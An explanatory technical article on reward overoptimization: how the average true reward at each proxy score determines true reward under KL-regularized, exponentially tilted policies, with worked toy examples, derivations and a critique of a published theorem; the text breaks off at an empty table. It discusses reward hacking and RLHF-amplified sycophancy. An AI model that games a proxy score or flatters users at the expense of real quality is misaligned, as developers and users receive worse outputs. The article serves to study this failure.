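# How the average true reward at each proxy score shapes true reward under exponential tilting

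## What are proxy reward, true reward and an exponentially tilted policy?

Developers usually finish training a language model by adjusting it so that its outputs score higher on a numerical measure of quality. The measure only approximates what the developers want, and if training pushes the score far enough, the outputs can get worse. This is called reward hacking or overoptimization, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. For one idealized form of this training, a short formula gives the trained model exactly, so one can calculate how true quality changes as training pushes the score higher.

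Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats the model as a probability distribution over whole outputs. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, which here are outputs. The distribution before optimization is the base policy, π0. The proxy reward U(y) is the score for an output y that training tries to increase. It often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from examples to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. The true reward V(y) is the quality the developers want. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it as often latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly in an output.

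Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the base policy can give only four answers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Output | Base probability π0 | Proxy reward U | True reward V |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It depends." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "About ten minutes." | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| "About two minutes." | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A confident page about eggs that never gives a time | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

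The proxy here rewards definite-sounding text. It scores the correct answer above the evasive one, but it gives "ten minutes" and "two minutes" the same score, and it scores the useless page highest. Under the base policy, the average proxy reward is 0.6 and the average true reward is 0.3.

### The objective and its solution

Training that simply maximized U would make the model produce the useless page every time. The usual remedy is to charge the new policy for moving away from the base policy. The charge is proportional to the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

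KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y)),

where the sum runs over outputs. In words, it is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy π, of the log of how much more likely π makes them than π0 did. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A policy that always gives the useless page has a KL divergence of log(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats.

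The training objective is then to choose π so as to maximize

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where E_π means the average over outputs drawn from π and the KL coefficient β > 0 is the price of a nat. This is the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, present it. They give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

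At β = 1 the base policy earns 0.6 in the egg example, since it pays no penalty. Always giving the page earns 2 − 2.3 = −0.3. The best policy lies somewhere between, and a few lines of algebra find it. Define

π_λ(y) = π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(U(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives

U(y) = β·log(π_λ(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z.

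Now put this expression for U into the objective. The π0 terms cancel, and what remains is

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖π0) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_λ, so π_λ is the unique maximizer. For the egg question at β = 1, the maximum is log Z, about 0.84.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) reaches the same result using only the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. This requires only that Z be finite, which holds whenever there are finitely many outputs or U has an upper bound. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know π_λ as a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and by 2007 control theorists had derived the same form for problems with a KL penalty. Dymetman remarks that researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

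The policy π_λ is called exponentially tilted because it multiplies each base probability by exp(λU), where U is the proxy reward and λ = 1/β is the tilting strength. Adding a constant to every proxy score for a prompt doesn't change the policy, because the multiplier and Z change by the same factor.

As β goes to infinity, λ goes to zero, all the multipliers approach one, and the tilted policy returns to the base policy. As β goes to zero, λ goes to infinity and the policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest proxy reward. If several outputs tie for the top score, the probability is divided among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Korbak and colleagues call this second case, where there is no penalty, "distribution collapse". They point out that it would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because the policy would still put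 all its probability on the single best sequence.

Symbols vary between papers. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) write β for the tilting strength, which is the inverse of the β used here. They also say that treating post-training as an exact tilt is a simplifying assumption. Nobody can compute the tilt exactly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every possible text.

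### True reward at a given proxy score, and along the tilt

Two functions of true reward matter from here on. The first is a conditional expectation, which is an average taken over only those cases that meet some condition. Draw many outputs from the base policy, keep only those whose proxy reward equals u, and average their true reward. The result is

m(u) = E[V | U = u],

where the bar means "given that". If proxy scores vary continuously, so that no two outputs share one exactly, the average runs over a narrow band of scores around u, and m(u) is the limit as the band shrinks. Statisticians call such a function a regression, and the name regression curve for m does not imply a straight line. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis of a sampling method on the same function, under a different letter.

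For the egg question, m(0) = m(2) = 0. At a score of 1, the base policy gives the right answer three times as often as the wrong one, so m(1) = 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. These values don't depend on λ.

The second function is the gold curve,

G(λ) = Σ π_λ(y)·V(y),

the expected true reward of the tilted policy. One can plot it against λ or against KL divergence. The order of the points is the same either way, because KL divergence increases with λ unless all outputs have the same proxy reward. Here are both rewards for the egg question as the KL coefficient shrinks:

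| KL coefficient β | Tilting strength λ | Probability of the useless page | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Expected true reward G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.83 | 1.82 | 1.56 | 0.12 |
| 0 | ∞ | 1 | 2 | 2.30 | 0 |

Expected proxy reward rises from each row of the table to the next, while expected true reward rises slightly and then falls to zero. Overoptimization here means the range in which more optimization raises expected proxy reward but lowers expected true reward.

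### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring such a curve on a real model takes many judgments of true quality, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters and defined true reward as its score. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth of the comparisons for testing. Since the gold model can score any output without human labelling, they could track true reward, so defined, however far they optimized. The terms "gold reward" and "gold curve" come from this design. They acknowledge that it leaves out any gap between the labels and what people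 actually want.

They optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n, the model draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward; the KL divergence then follows from n alone, as log n − (n−1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning with the algorithm PPO, which changes the model's weights. Both times gold reward first rose and later fell, while proxy reward went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and setting gold reward to zero at the start, they fitted

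- gold reward = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- gold reward = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

with separate values of α and β for each method. The best-of-n form is a parabola in d with its peak at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning form peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and comes down more gently.

The β in these fits is a fitted number that measures how strongly the curve bends downward, not the KL coefficient. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except one batch, where the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

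Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results of a run up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably does not hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite, but they kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. Both formulas summarize the data, and the paper does not derive them from the properties of a proxy. The fitted coefficients did change smoothly with the size of the proxy model, and the true-reward curves bent down less for larger proxies.

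The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. One riddle asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples it was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They studied both best-of-n and the tilted policy, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. For both methods, they found that the highest gold reward reached grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

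### Which curve?

Khalaf and colleagues list four possible outcomes of optimizing an imperfect proxy with a broad family of methods that includes best-of-n. True reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start.

The size of a proxy's error also doesn't determine whether optimizing it does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Even if the constant is a hundred points, the proxy ranks outputs perfectly, and optimizing it does no harm. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a proxy that does harm despite a small average error. Their base policy almost always produces a good output (true reward 0) and produces bad outputs (true reward −1) with a small total probability ε. The proxy correctly scores the good output 0 but gives the bad ones a score of γ >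 0. Its mean squared error on samples from the base policy is ε(1 + γ)², which is only 0.004 for ε = 0.001 and γ = 1. But at a tilting strength of 10 the bad outputs already have about 96% of the probability, and any amount of tilting lowers the average true reward.

So a proxy's average error, even when tiny or enormous, doesn't determine whether the proxy is harmless or ruinous. Which property of the proxy does determine the curve?

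## Why does true reward depend only on its average at each proxy score?

When a policy is an exact exponential tilt, its gold curve depends only on the regression curve m and how often the base policy produces each proxy score. Outputs with the same proxy score can differ widely in true reward without affecting the curve, as long as their average stays the same. This follows from the formula for the tilted policy alone.

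### Grouping outputs by score

Tilting multiplies the base probability of every output with proxy reward u by the same factor, exp(λu)/Z. This can make these outputs more or less likely as a group, but it doesn't change their probabilities relative to one another. In the egg example, "About ten minutes" stays three times as likely as "About two minutes" at every λ.

The average true reward within the group therefore stays at m(u). Write p0(u) for the base policy's probability of producing a score of u. Under the tilted policy this becomes p0(u)·exp(λu)/Z, and averaging over the groups gives

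G(λ) = Σ p0(u)·exp(λu)·m(u) / Σ p0(u)·exp(λu),

where both sums run over scores. With E0 for an average under the base policy, the same formula reads

G(λ) = E0[m(U)·exp(λU)] / E0[exp(λU)].

The true reward V now appears only through m. For the egg question at λ = 1, the tilted policy produces a score of 1 with probability 0.467. Since m(1) = 0.75 and m is zero at the other two scores, G(1) = 0.467 × 0.75 = 0.35, which agrees with the direct calculation.

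For continuous scores, integrals replace the sums. The identity holds for one prompt at a time, so the curve for a set of prompts is the average of their separate curves. The identity also requires that the probabilities of outputs with equal proxy scores be scaled by the same factor, which may not happen in real training.

The function m distinguishes the two proxies that made average error look uninformative. A proxy that exceeds the true reward by a hundred points has m(u) = u − 100, a rising line. The proxy of Dandapanthula and colleagues, which overrates rare bad outputs, has only two scores, and m falls from m(0) = 0 to m(γ) = −1. The bad outputs add little to the proxy's average error, but m(γ) averages over them alone, so their rarity doesn't affect it.

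When true reward varies among outputs with the same proxy score, tilting by the proxy gains less than tilting by the true reward itself. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) study generative models steered by several proxies at once. They split the variance of the true reward into two parts: the variance of its conditional mean given the proxy scores, and the average variance that remains at fixed scores. Tilting weakly by the conditional mean raises true reward by about λ times the first part, and tilting by the true reward would add about λ times the second. The leftover variance therefore limits the gain from the proxies, and no recombination of them can remove it, but it doesn't turn a gain into a loss.

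### An example with three scores

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) simplifies the problem to a finite list of answers, so the tilted policy, its KL divergence and its true reward are all explicit sums. (The printed formula for true reward has an extra factor of λ, which does not belong in an average.) One example has three answers, one with true reward 1 and two with true reward 0. The training data compare the good answer with one bad answer 1,000 times and with the other once. Because labels are noisy, the single comparison favors the bad answer with probability 0.27. When it does, the fitted reward model scores that bad answer above the good one by an unlimited margin, and the true rewards, from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 0, 1, 0.

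A version with finite scores shows the whole curve. The numbers are again invented.

| Proxy score u | Base probability p0(u) | Mean true reward m(u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0 |

Only a score of 1 contributes any true reward, so G(λ) is just the tilted probability of that score:

G(λ) = 0.09·exp(λ) / (0.90 + 0.09·exp(λ) + 0.01·exp(2λ)).

If we divide the numerator and denominator by exp(λ), the numerator becomes 0.09 and the denominator becomes 0.09 + 0.90·exp(−λ) + 0.01·exp(λ). The last two terms have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. G therefore reaches its maximum when exp(2λ) = 90, or λ = ½ ln 90 ≈ 2.25.

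| Tilting strength λ | Probability of score 0 | Probability of score 2 | Expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) | Expected true reward G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.315 |
| 2.25 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 2.49 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.94 | 1.94 | 4.22 | 0.057 |

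At first, a score of 1 gains probability mainly at the expense of the worthless outputs that score 0. But each unit of λ multiplies the odds of a 2 against a 1 by e, about 2.7. A score of 2 starts out one-ninth as likely as a score of 1, becomes more likely just before the peak, and eventually has nearly all the probability.

### The slope of the gold curve

How fast does true reward change at a given λ? Write G as N/Z, where N = E0[V·exp(λU)] and Z = E0[exp(λU)]. Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of U in each average, so N′ = E0[VU·exp(λU)] and Z′ = E0[U·exp(λU)]. The quotient rule then gives

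G′(λ) = N′/Z − (N/Z)·(Z′/Z) = E_λ[VU] − E_λ[V]·E_λ[U],

with E_λ for an average under the tilted policy. The right-hand side is the covariance of V and U under that policy. It is positive when outputs with above-average proxy reward tend to have above-average true reward as well. Since U is constant within a group of equal scores, averaging V within each group changes nothing, and

G′(λ) = Cov_λ(V, U) = Cov_λ(m(U), U).

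In the three-score example, the covariance is G(λ)·(1 − E_λ[U]). True reward therefore rises exactly when expected proxy reward is below 1. In the table, expected proxy reward is 1.00 where true reward peaks.

Replacing V with U shows that expected proxy reward changes at the rate Var_λ(U), the variance of the proxy reward under the tilted policy. A variance can't be negative, so expected proxy reward never falls as λ grows. In *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) derives the same two derivatives for a tilted distribution over prompts and notes that the proxy value can keep rising while the true value stalls or falls. Khalaf and colleagues find the best tilting strength by locating the point where the covariance between proxy and true reward reaches zero.

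KL divergence needs one more step. Taking the log of π_λ(y)/π0(y) gives λU(y) − log Z, and the average of this under the tilted policy is

KL = λ·E_λ[U] − log Z.

The derivative of log Z is E_λ[U], and it cancels the first part of the derivative of λ·E_λ[U]. What is left is

dKL/dλ = λ·Var_λ(U).

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) contains the same derivation for policies tilted by an estimate of each action's value. The variance is positive unless all outputs have the same proxy score, so the derivation proves that KL divergence rises with λ. The gold curve therefore has the same ups and downs whether it is plotted against λ or KL divergence.

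Dividing the two derivatives gives the change in true reward per nat:

dG/dKL = Cov_λ(V, U) / (λ·Var_λ(U)) = β·b(λ), where b(λ) = Cov_λ(V, U) / Var_λ(U).

If one draws many outputs from the tilted policy, plots true reward against proxy reward and fits a straight line by least squares, b(λ) is the slope of that line, even if the points lie far from it.

An extra nat of KL divergence increases expected proxy reward by β units, since β is the rate at which the objective trades one for the other. True reward changes by b(λ) for each of those units. In the example at λ = 1, β is 1 and b is 0.40, so true reward rises by 0.40 per nat. At λ = 3, β is 1/3 and b is −0.24, so true reward falls by 0.08 per nat. Because β is always positive, the sign of b determines whether true reward rises or falls.

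### Which parts of the regression count

The fitted line changes with λ even though m does not, because the tilted policy moves its outputs to different scores. To see how, suppose first that scores are continuous and m is smooth. Then m(U) is its value at the lowest score plus everything it gains or loses on the way up to U:

m(U) = m(lowest) + ∫ m′(u)·1{U > u} du.

Here 1{U > u} equals 1 if U is above u and 0 otherwise. The covariance of m(U) with U is the average of m(U)·(U − Ū), where Ū stands for E_λ[U]. The constant m(lowest) contributes nothing, because U − Ū averages to zero. Taking the average inside the integral gives

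G′(λ) = ∫ m′(u)·w(u) du, where w(u) = E_λ[(U − Ū)·1{U > u}].

The weight w(u) is never negative. If u is above the average score Ū, every output scoring above u has U − Ū > 0. If u is below Ū, the outputs left out all have U − Ū < 0. The deviations of all outputs average to zero, so the remaining outputs must contribute zero or more. The gold curve's slope is therefore a sum of the slopes of m with nonnegative weights, and true reward can fall only if m falls somewhere.

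Setting m(u) = u shows that the weights add up to Var_λ(U), so b(λ), which is the sum divided by that variance, is a weighted average of the slopes of m. The economist Shlomo Yitzhaki published this fact about fitted lines in 1996. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, restates the theorem and notes that the weight is highest at the mean and falls to zero at the ends of the range. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, extend the result to discrete and mixed distributions, and to curves with kinks. They stress that because the weights are non-negative, if the underlying slopes all have the same sign, the fitted slope has that sign too.

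One can also write the weight as

w(u) = P(U ≤ u)·P(U > u)·(E_λ[U | U > u] − E_λ[U | U ≤ u]),

with P for probability under the tilted policy. A stretch of m matters to the extent that the policy places outputs on both sides of it, and more so if they are far apart. This explains what happens as λ grows. Few outputs remain below a low score, so the weight there dwindles. The peak of the weight sits at the average proxy reward and moves up with it. The slope of m among mediocre outputs governs the early part of the gold curve, and its slope among the highest-scoring outputs governs the late part.

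With discrete scores, m changes in steps. In the three-score example, it rises by 1 between scores 0 and 1 and falls by 1 between scores 1 and 2. The weights on these steps are P(U = 0)·Ū and P(U = 2)·(2 − Ū), respectively.

| Tilting strength λ | Weight on the step up | Weight on the step down | Share of weight on the step down | Fitted slope b(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.019 | 16% | 0.68 |
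| 1 | 0.238 | 0.102 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 2.25 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.320 | 62% | −0.24 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.061 | 89% | −0.78 |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, reach a similar conclusion about high scores from a case with no variation in quality within a score. They assume that the proxy is a one-to-one function of the true reward, and that under the base policy both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The regression curve is then the inverse of that function, and the central identity becomes

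G(λ) = λ·∫ m(u)·exp(λu) du / (exp(λ) − 1),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The exponential inside the integral makes errors near the top of the range count most.

They calculated what happens when the proxy reverses the order of the best outputs, or of the worst. A proxy that reverses the best outputs can look acceptable at small KL divergence, but its win rate against the base policy collapses as KL divergence grows. If the proxy ranks only the best 10% of outputs correctly and misgrades the rest, the win rate comes close to the best achievable at moderate KL divergence. These are exact calculations on an idealized model, so the percentages may not carry over to a real reward model.

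### What correlation can predict

Researchers often judge a proxy by its correlation with true reward on samples from the base policy. To see how much of the gold curve this number determines, start from an exact formula for the total gain. The average of V under the tilted policy is E0[V·exp(λU)]/Z. Subtracting the base average E0[V] gives

G(λ) − G(0) = Cov0(V, exp(λU)) / Z,

where Cov0 is a covariance under the base policy. Three groups published this identity in 2026: Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*; Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*; and Sargood and colleagues.

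For small λ, exp(λU) is approximately 1 + λU and Z is approximately 1, so the gain is about λ·Cov0(V, U). Over the same range the variance of U has hardly changed from its base value, and adding up dKL/dλ = λ·Var_λ(U) from zero gives KL ≈ ½λ²·Var0(U). Solving this for λ and substituting,

G − G(0) ≈ ρ·sd(V)·√(2·KL),

where ρ is the correlation between true and proxy reward under the base policy and sd(V) is the standard deviation of true reward there. Variation in quality within a score still has no effect. It raises sd(V) and lowers ρ by the same factor, so their product stays put.

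The gold curve of an exact tilt with finite variances is therefore approximately linear near the origin when plotted against the square root of KL divergence, unlike the curve given by Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula.

When the quantity measured is the proxy reward itself, ρ is 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the square-root law then holds exactly, at any KL divergence, if the proxy reward is normally distributed under the base policy. Mroueh and Nitsure had earlier shown that the gain is at most a multiple of √KL for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

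Shapira and colleagues apply the same mathematics to sycophancy, measured as how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Under weak tilting, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger tilting, it rises if agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(λU), and a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can dominate that average. Sycophancy can therefore rise under strong tilting even if it fell under weak tilting.

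The three-score example has the same kind of reversal, in the opposite direction. If all outputs with the same proxy score have the same true reward, the correlation under the base policy is 0.82, which most people would consider excellent for a reward model. At 0.12 nats, the square-root law predicts a gain of 0.116, and the actual gain is 0.111. At 1.27 nats, where true reward peaks, the law predicts 0.37, and the actual gain is 0.23. At 4.22 nats, the law predicts 0.68, but true reward is 0.03 below its starting value.

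We can keep the proxy and the base policy but replace the true reward with one whose regression on the proxy is the straight line m(u) = 0.015 + 0.68u, adding enough variation within each proxy score to match the original's standard deviation. This second true reward also has the same base average as the first and the same correlation of 0.82 with the proxy. The two gold curves start at the same value, but by λ = 5 the first has fallen to 0.06 and the second has climbed to 1.33.

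## Which shapes of the regression make true reward rise, level off or fall?

The true reward that keeps climbing has a straight line as its regression curve m, but true reward can also climb steadily when m isn't straight. The slope of the gold curve G is a sum of the changes in m with nonnegative weights, so G never decreases if m never decreases, whatever the base distribution of scores. Likewise, G never increases if m never increases.

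The condition concerns the average true reward at each score, so it doesn't require an accurate proxy. Suppose outputs that pass a pass/fail check are correct 51% of the time and those that fail are correct 49% of the time. The check is nearly useless for identifying correct outputs, but tilting toward it doesn't lower true reward at any strength. Tilting toward the three-score proxy lowers true reward a great deal, despite their high correlation, because m drops at the proxy's top score.

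If m is lower at one proxy score than at a smaller one, true reward is not guaranteed to rise as tilting increases. It would fall for a base policy that produced only those two scores. It might still rise for other base policies, so a prediction has to account for the whole shape of m.

### Counting crossings

Pick any level c and ask how often true reward can cross it. Subtracting c from the central formula gives

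G(λ) − c = E0[(m(U) − c)·exp(λU)] / Z.

As λ increases, G − c changes sign no more often than m − c does as the score increases. Since Z is positive, only the numerator matters. With a finite list of scores u_i, the numerator is

F(λ) = Σ a_i·exp(λu_i), where a_i = p0(u_i)·(m(u_i) − c).

If the scores are whole numbers, F is a polynomial in x = exp(λ), and the claim is Descartes' rule of signs. A polynomial has at most as many positive roots as there are sign changes in its coefficients, taken in order. In the three-score example with c = 0.3, the polynomial −0.27 + 0.063x − 0.003x² has two sign changes and two positive roots, 6 and 15. True reward therefore rises past 0.3 at λ = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 and falls back below it at λ = ln 15 ≈ 2.71. With c = 0.4 there are still two sign changes but no real roots, because true reward never gets above 0.322.

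For scores that aren't whole numbers, a short proof uses Rolle's theorem, by which the derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function. The first step is to multiply F by exp(−λs), where s is a number between two neighboring scores where the coefficients change sign. This doesn't move F's zeros. Differentiating the product then multiplies each a_i by u_i − s, which is negative for scores below s and positive for scores above it. The coefficients below s flip sign, so the sign change at s disappears and the others remain. Differentiation also removes at most one zero, by Rolle's theorem. If there were k sign changes at the start, k rounds leave a sum whose terms all have the same sign. Such a sum has no zeros, so F has at most k. Gui and colleagues use this argument, which they credit to Laguerre, for best-of-n. When scores are continuous, integrals replace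 the sums.

The property of exp(λu) behind this result is called total positivity. Choose any k increasing values of λ and any k increasing scores, and write the values of exp(λu) in a k-by-k grid. The function is totally positive if the determinant of every such grid is zero or more, and strictly so if every determinant is positive, as it is here. For k = 2 this means

exp(λ₁u₁)·exp(λ₂u₂) > exp(λ₁u₂)·exp(λ₂u₁)

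whenever λ₁ < λ₂ and u₁ < u₂. In words, raising λ always raises the odds of a higher score against a lower one. Samuel Karlin's monograph *Total Positivity* (1968) contains the general theorem: averaging a function with totally positive weights can't increase its number of sign changes.

If G − c changes sign as often as m − c, its signs also come in the same order, because the highest scores dominate F at large λ and F eventually takes the sign of m − c at the top of the range.

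Suppose m is single-peaked. For any constant c, m − c then changes sign at most twice, and if twice, it goes from negative to positive to negative. G − c can change sign twice only in the same order, so the gold curve G has no dip, meaning a point lower than the curve both somewhere before it and somewhere after it. If there were a dip, G − c would go from positive to negative to positive for a c slightly above its bottom. G therefore rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises to a single peak and then falls. Applying the same argument to −m shows that if m has a single valley, G rises throughout, falls throughout, or falls to a single valley and then rises.

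The theorem gives less information about more complicated regression curves. It limits how often G crosses a level, but this doesn't generally limit its number of turning points. For example, a long climb interrupted by twenty small dips at different heights has forty turning points but may cross no level more than three times.

### Where the curve starts and ends

As the approximation for weak tilting showed, the sign of Cov0(V, U), the covariance under the base policy, gives the starting direction.

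If the proxy has a highest possible score, the tilted policy ends up at or near that score as λ grows, so G approaches the value of m there. For continuous scores, this value is the limit of m as the score approaches the top, if that limit exists. A bound that Gui and colleagues derive for another tilted distribution shows how fast this happens. The probability of scoring at least δ below the top, divided by the probability of scoring within δ/2 of it, is at most exp(−λδ/2)/p, where p is the base probability of scoring within δ/2 of the top. If δ = 1 and p is one in a million, the ratio must be below 1% once λ exceeds about 37.

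Putting the ends together with the single-peak result gives a criterion for overoptimization. True reward rises and then falls if

- m is single-peaked,
- Cov0(V, U) is positive, and
- m at the top of the proxy's range is below its peak.

The positive starting covariance means that G rises at first, so it cannot fall throughout. It cannot rise throughout either. Let c be the value of m at the top score. Just below the scores where m settles at c, m is higher than c, so G − c is positive for all large λ. G therefore approaches its limit, c, from above, which requires it to fall. The three-score example meets all three conditions, with a starting covariance of 0.08.

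| Shape of m | Starting covariance | Gold curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, never falls | positive | rises throughout |
| Single peak, ends below it | positive | rises, then falls |
| Single peak, ends below it | zero or negative | falls throughout |
| Single valley, ends above it | negative | falls, then rises |
| Single valley, ends above it | zero or positive | rises throughout |
| Falls, never rises | negative | falls throughout |

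The same regression curve can make true reward rise and then fall, or fall from the start, depending on where the base policy's outputs lie along it. Tilting a policy by λ₁ and then by λ₂ is the same as tilting it once by λ₁ + λ₂, because the exponentials multiply. Suppose a developer uses the three-score policy at λ = 3, past the peak in true reward, as the base policy for a new round of training with the same proxy. The scores 0, 1 and 2 now start with probabilities of 0.13, 0.27 and 0.60. The regression curve hasn't changed, but the starting covariance is −0.12, so true reward falls from the first step.

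True reward also declines immediately when m falls everywhere, as it does for the proxy of Dandapanthula and colleagues that overrates rare bad outputs. Gui and colleagues saw an immediate decline in practice, when best-of-n selection with each of three reward models made generated programs less likely to be correct.

True reward can fall and then rise only if the regression has a valley, where average true reward falls and then rises as the proxy score increases. In an invented example, a proxy grades attempted proofs. Admitting defeat scores 0 and has a true reward of 0.5, a confident but wrong proof scores 1 and has a true reward of 0, and a correct proof scores 2 and has a true reward of 1. The base policy produces them with probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Average true reward drops from 0.32 at λ = 0 to 0.25 at λ = 1, because wrong proofs at first replace admissions of defeat. It passes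 its starting value again at λ ≈ 2.07 and reaches 0.89 at λ = 5. A developer who stopped when true reward first fell would miss this improvement.

True reward can fall from its peak and still end above where it was before training. If the highest score in the three-score example had a mean true reward of 0.5 instead of 0, the gold curve would start at 0.095, peak at 0.572 when λ ≈ 3.29, and settle at 0.5. Strong tilting leaves the model worse than the base policy only if m at the top score is below the base policy's average true reward.

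All this assumes that the regression curve m has a simple shape, but a language model's outputs are separate texts, and few of them have exactly the same score. If we apply the definition of m literally, it jumps up and down from one text to the next, as in Gao and colleagues' riddle, and the limit of the gold curve is the true reward of the single top-scoring text.

Averaging m over narrow bands of scores removes most of the jumps. Within a band of width h, tilting changes the relative probabilities of outputs by at most a factor of exp(λh). For λ = 10 and h = 0.001, this factor is about 1.01, a change of 1%, so the banded curve is accurate enough. When λ is comparable to 1/h, the individual outputs within each band matter.

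### Plateaus

True reward levels off without falling when m rises to a ceiling and stays there, so that higher proxy scores no longer predict better outputs. G keeps rising, but by less and less, as tilting removes the remaining probability from scores where m is below the ceiling. Gui and colleagues show that m has this kind of ceiling when the proxy's independent errors follow a Laplace distribution.

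True reward can also level off when outputs tie for the top proxy score. As tilting increases, true reward approaches the average over the tied outputs, and KL divergence from the base policy approaches log(1/q), where q is the base probability of a top score. Suppose the proxy is a set of unit tests and one in twenty programs from the base policy passes them all. The KL divergence then never exceeds log 20, or about 3 nats. If 80% of the passing programs are correct, the probability of a correct program levels off at 0.8.

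With only two possible scores, m either rises, falls or stays level between them, and the gold curve for a single prompt does the same. A pass/fail proxy therefore can't make true reward rise and then fall on any one prompt, but it can do so on the average over prompts. This can happen if, for example, half the outputs on prompt A pass and these are the correct ones, while only 1% on prompt B pass and these are the incorrect ones.

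| Tilting strength λ | True reward, prompt A | True reward, prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The average rises because true reward on prompt A increases quickly, and falls when the rare passing outputs on prompt B start to dominate. So a peak in a curve averaged over prompts doesn't prove that the curve for any single prompt has a peak.

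### Khalaf and colleagues' theorem

Khalaf and colleagues assert a much stronger result, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Their Theorem 1 covers families of distributions in which raising a parameter θ raises the odds of higher scores against lower ones, and the derivative of the log density with respect to θ increases with the score. Exponential tilts and best-of-n both meet these conditions. They conclude that, for any bounded true reward, expected true reward is either monotone in θ or has a single interior extremum.

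That leaves the four outcomes Khalaf and colleagues list. They call a rise followed by a fall "reward hacking" and a fall followed by a rise "reward grokking". Even if the theorem were correct, reward hacking would be only one of the four possible outcomes.

The theorem is false as stated because it places no condition on the shape of m. In one counterexample, the proxy has scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, with base probabilities proportional to 1, e^−5, e^−15 and e^−30 and mean true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 2.

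| Tilting strength λ | Most likely score | Its probability | Expected true reward G(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
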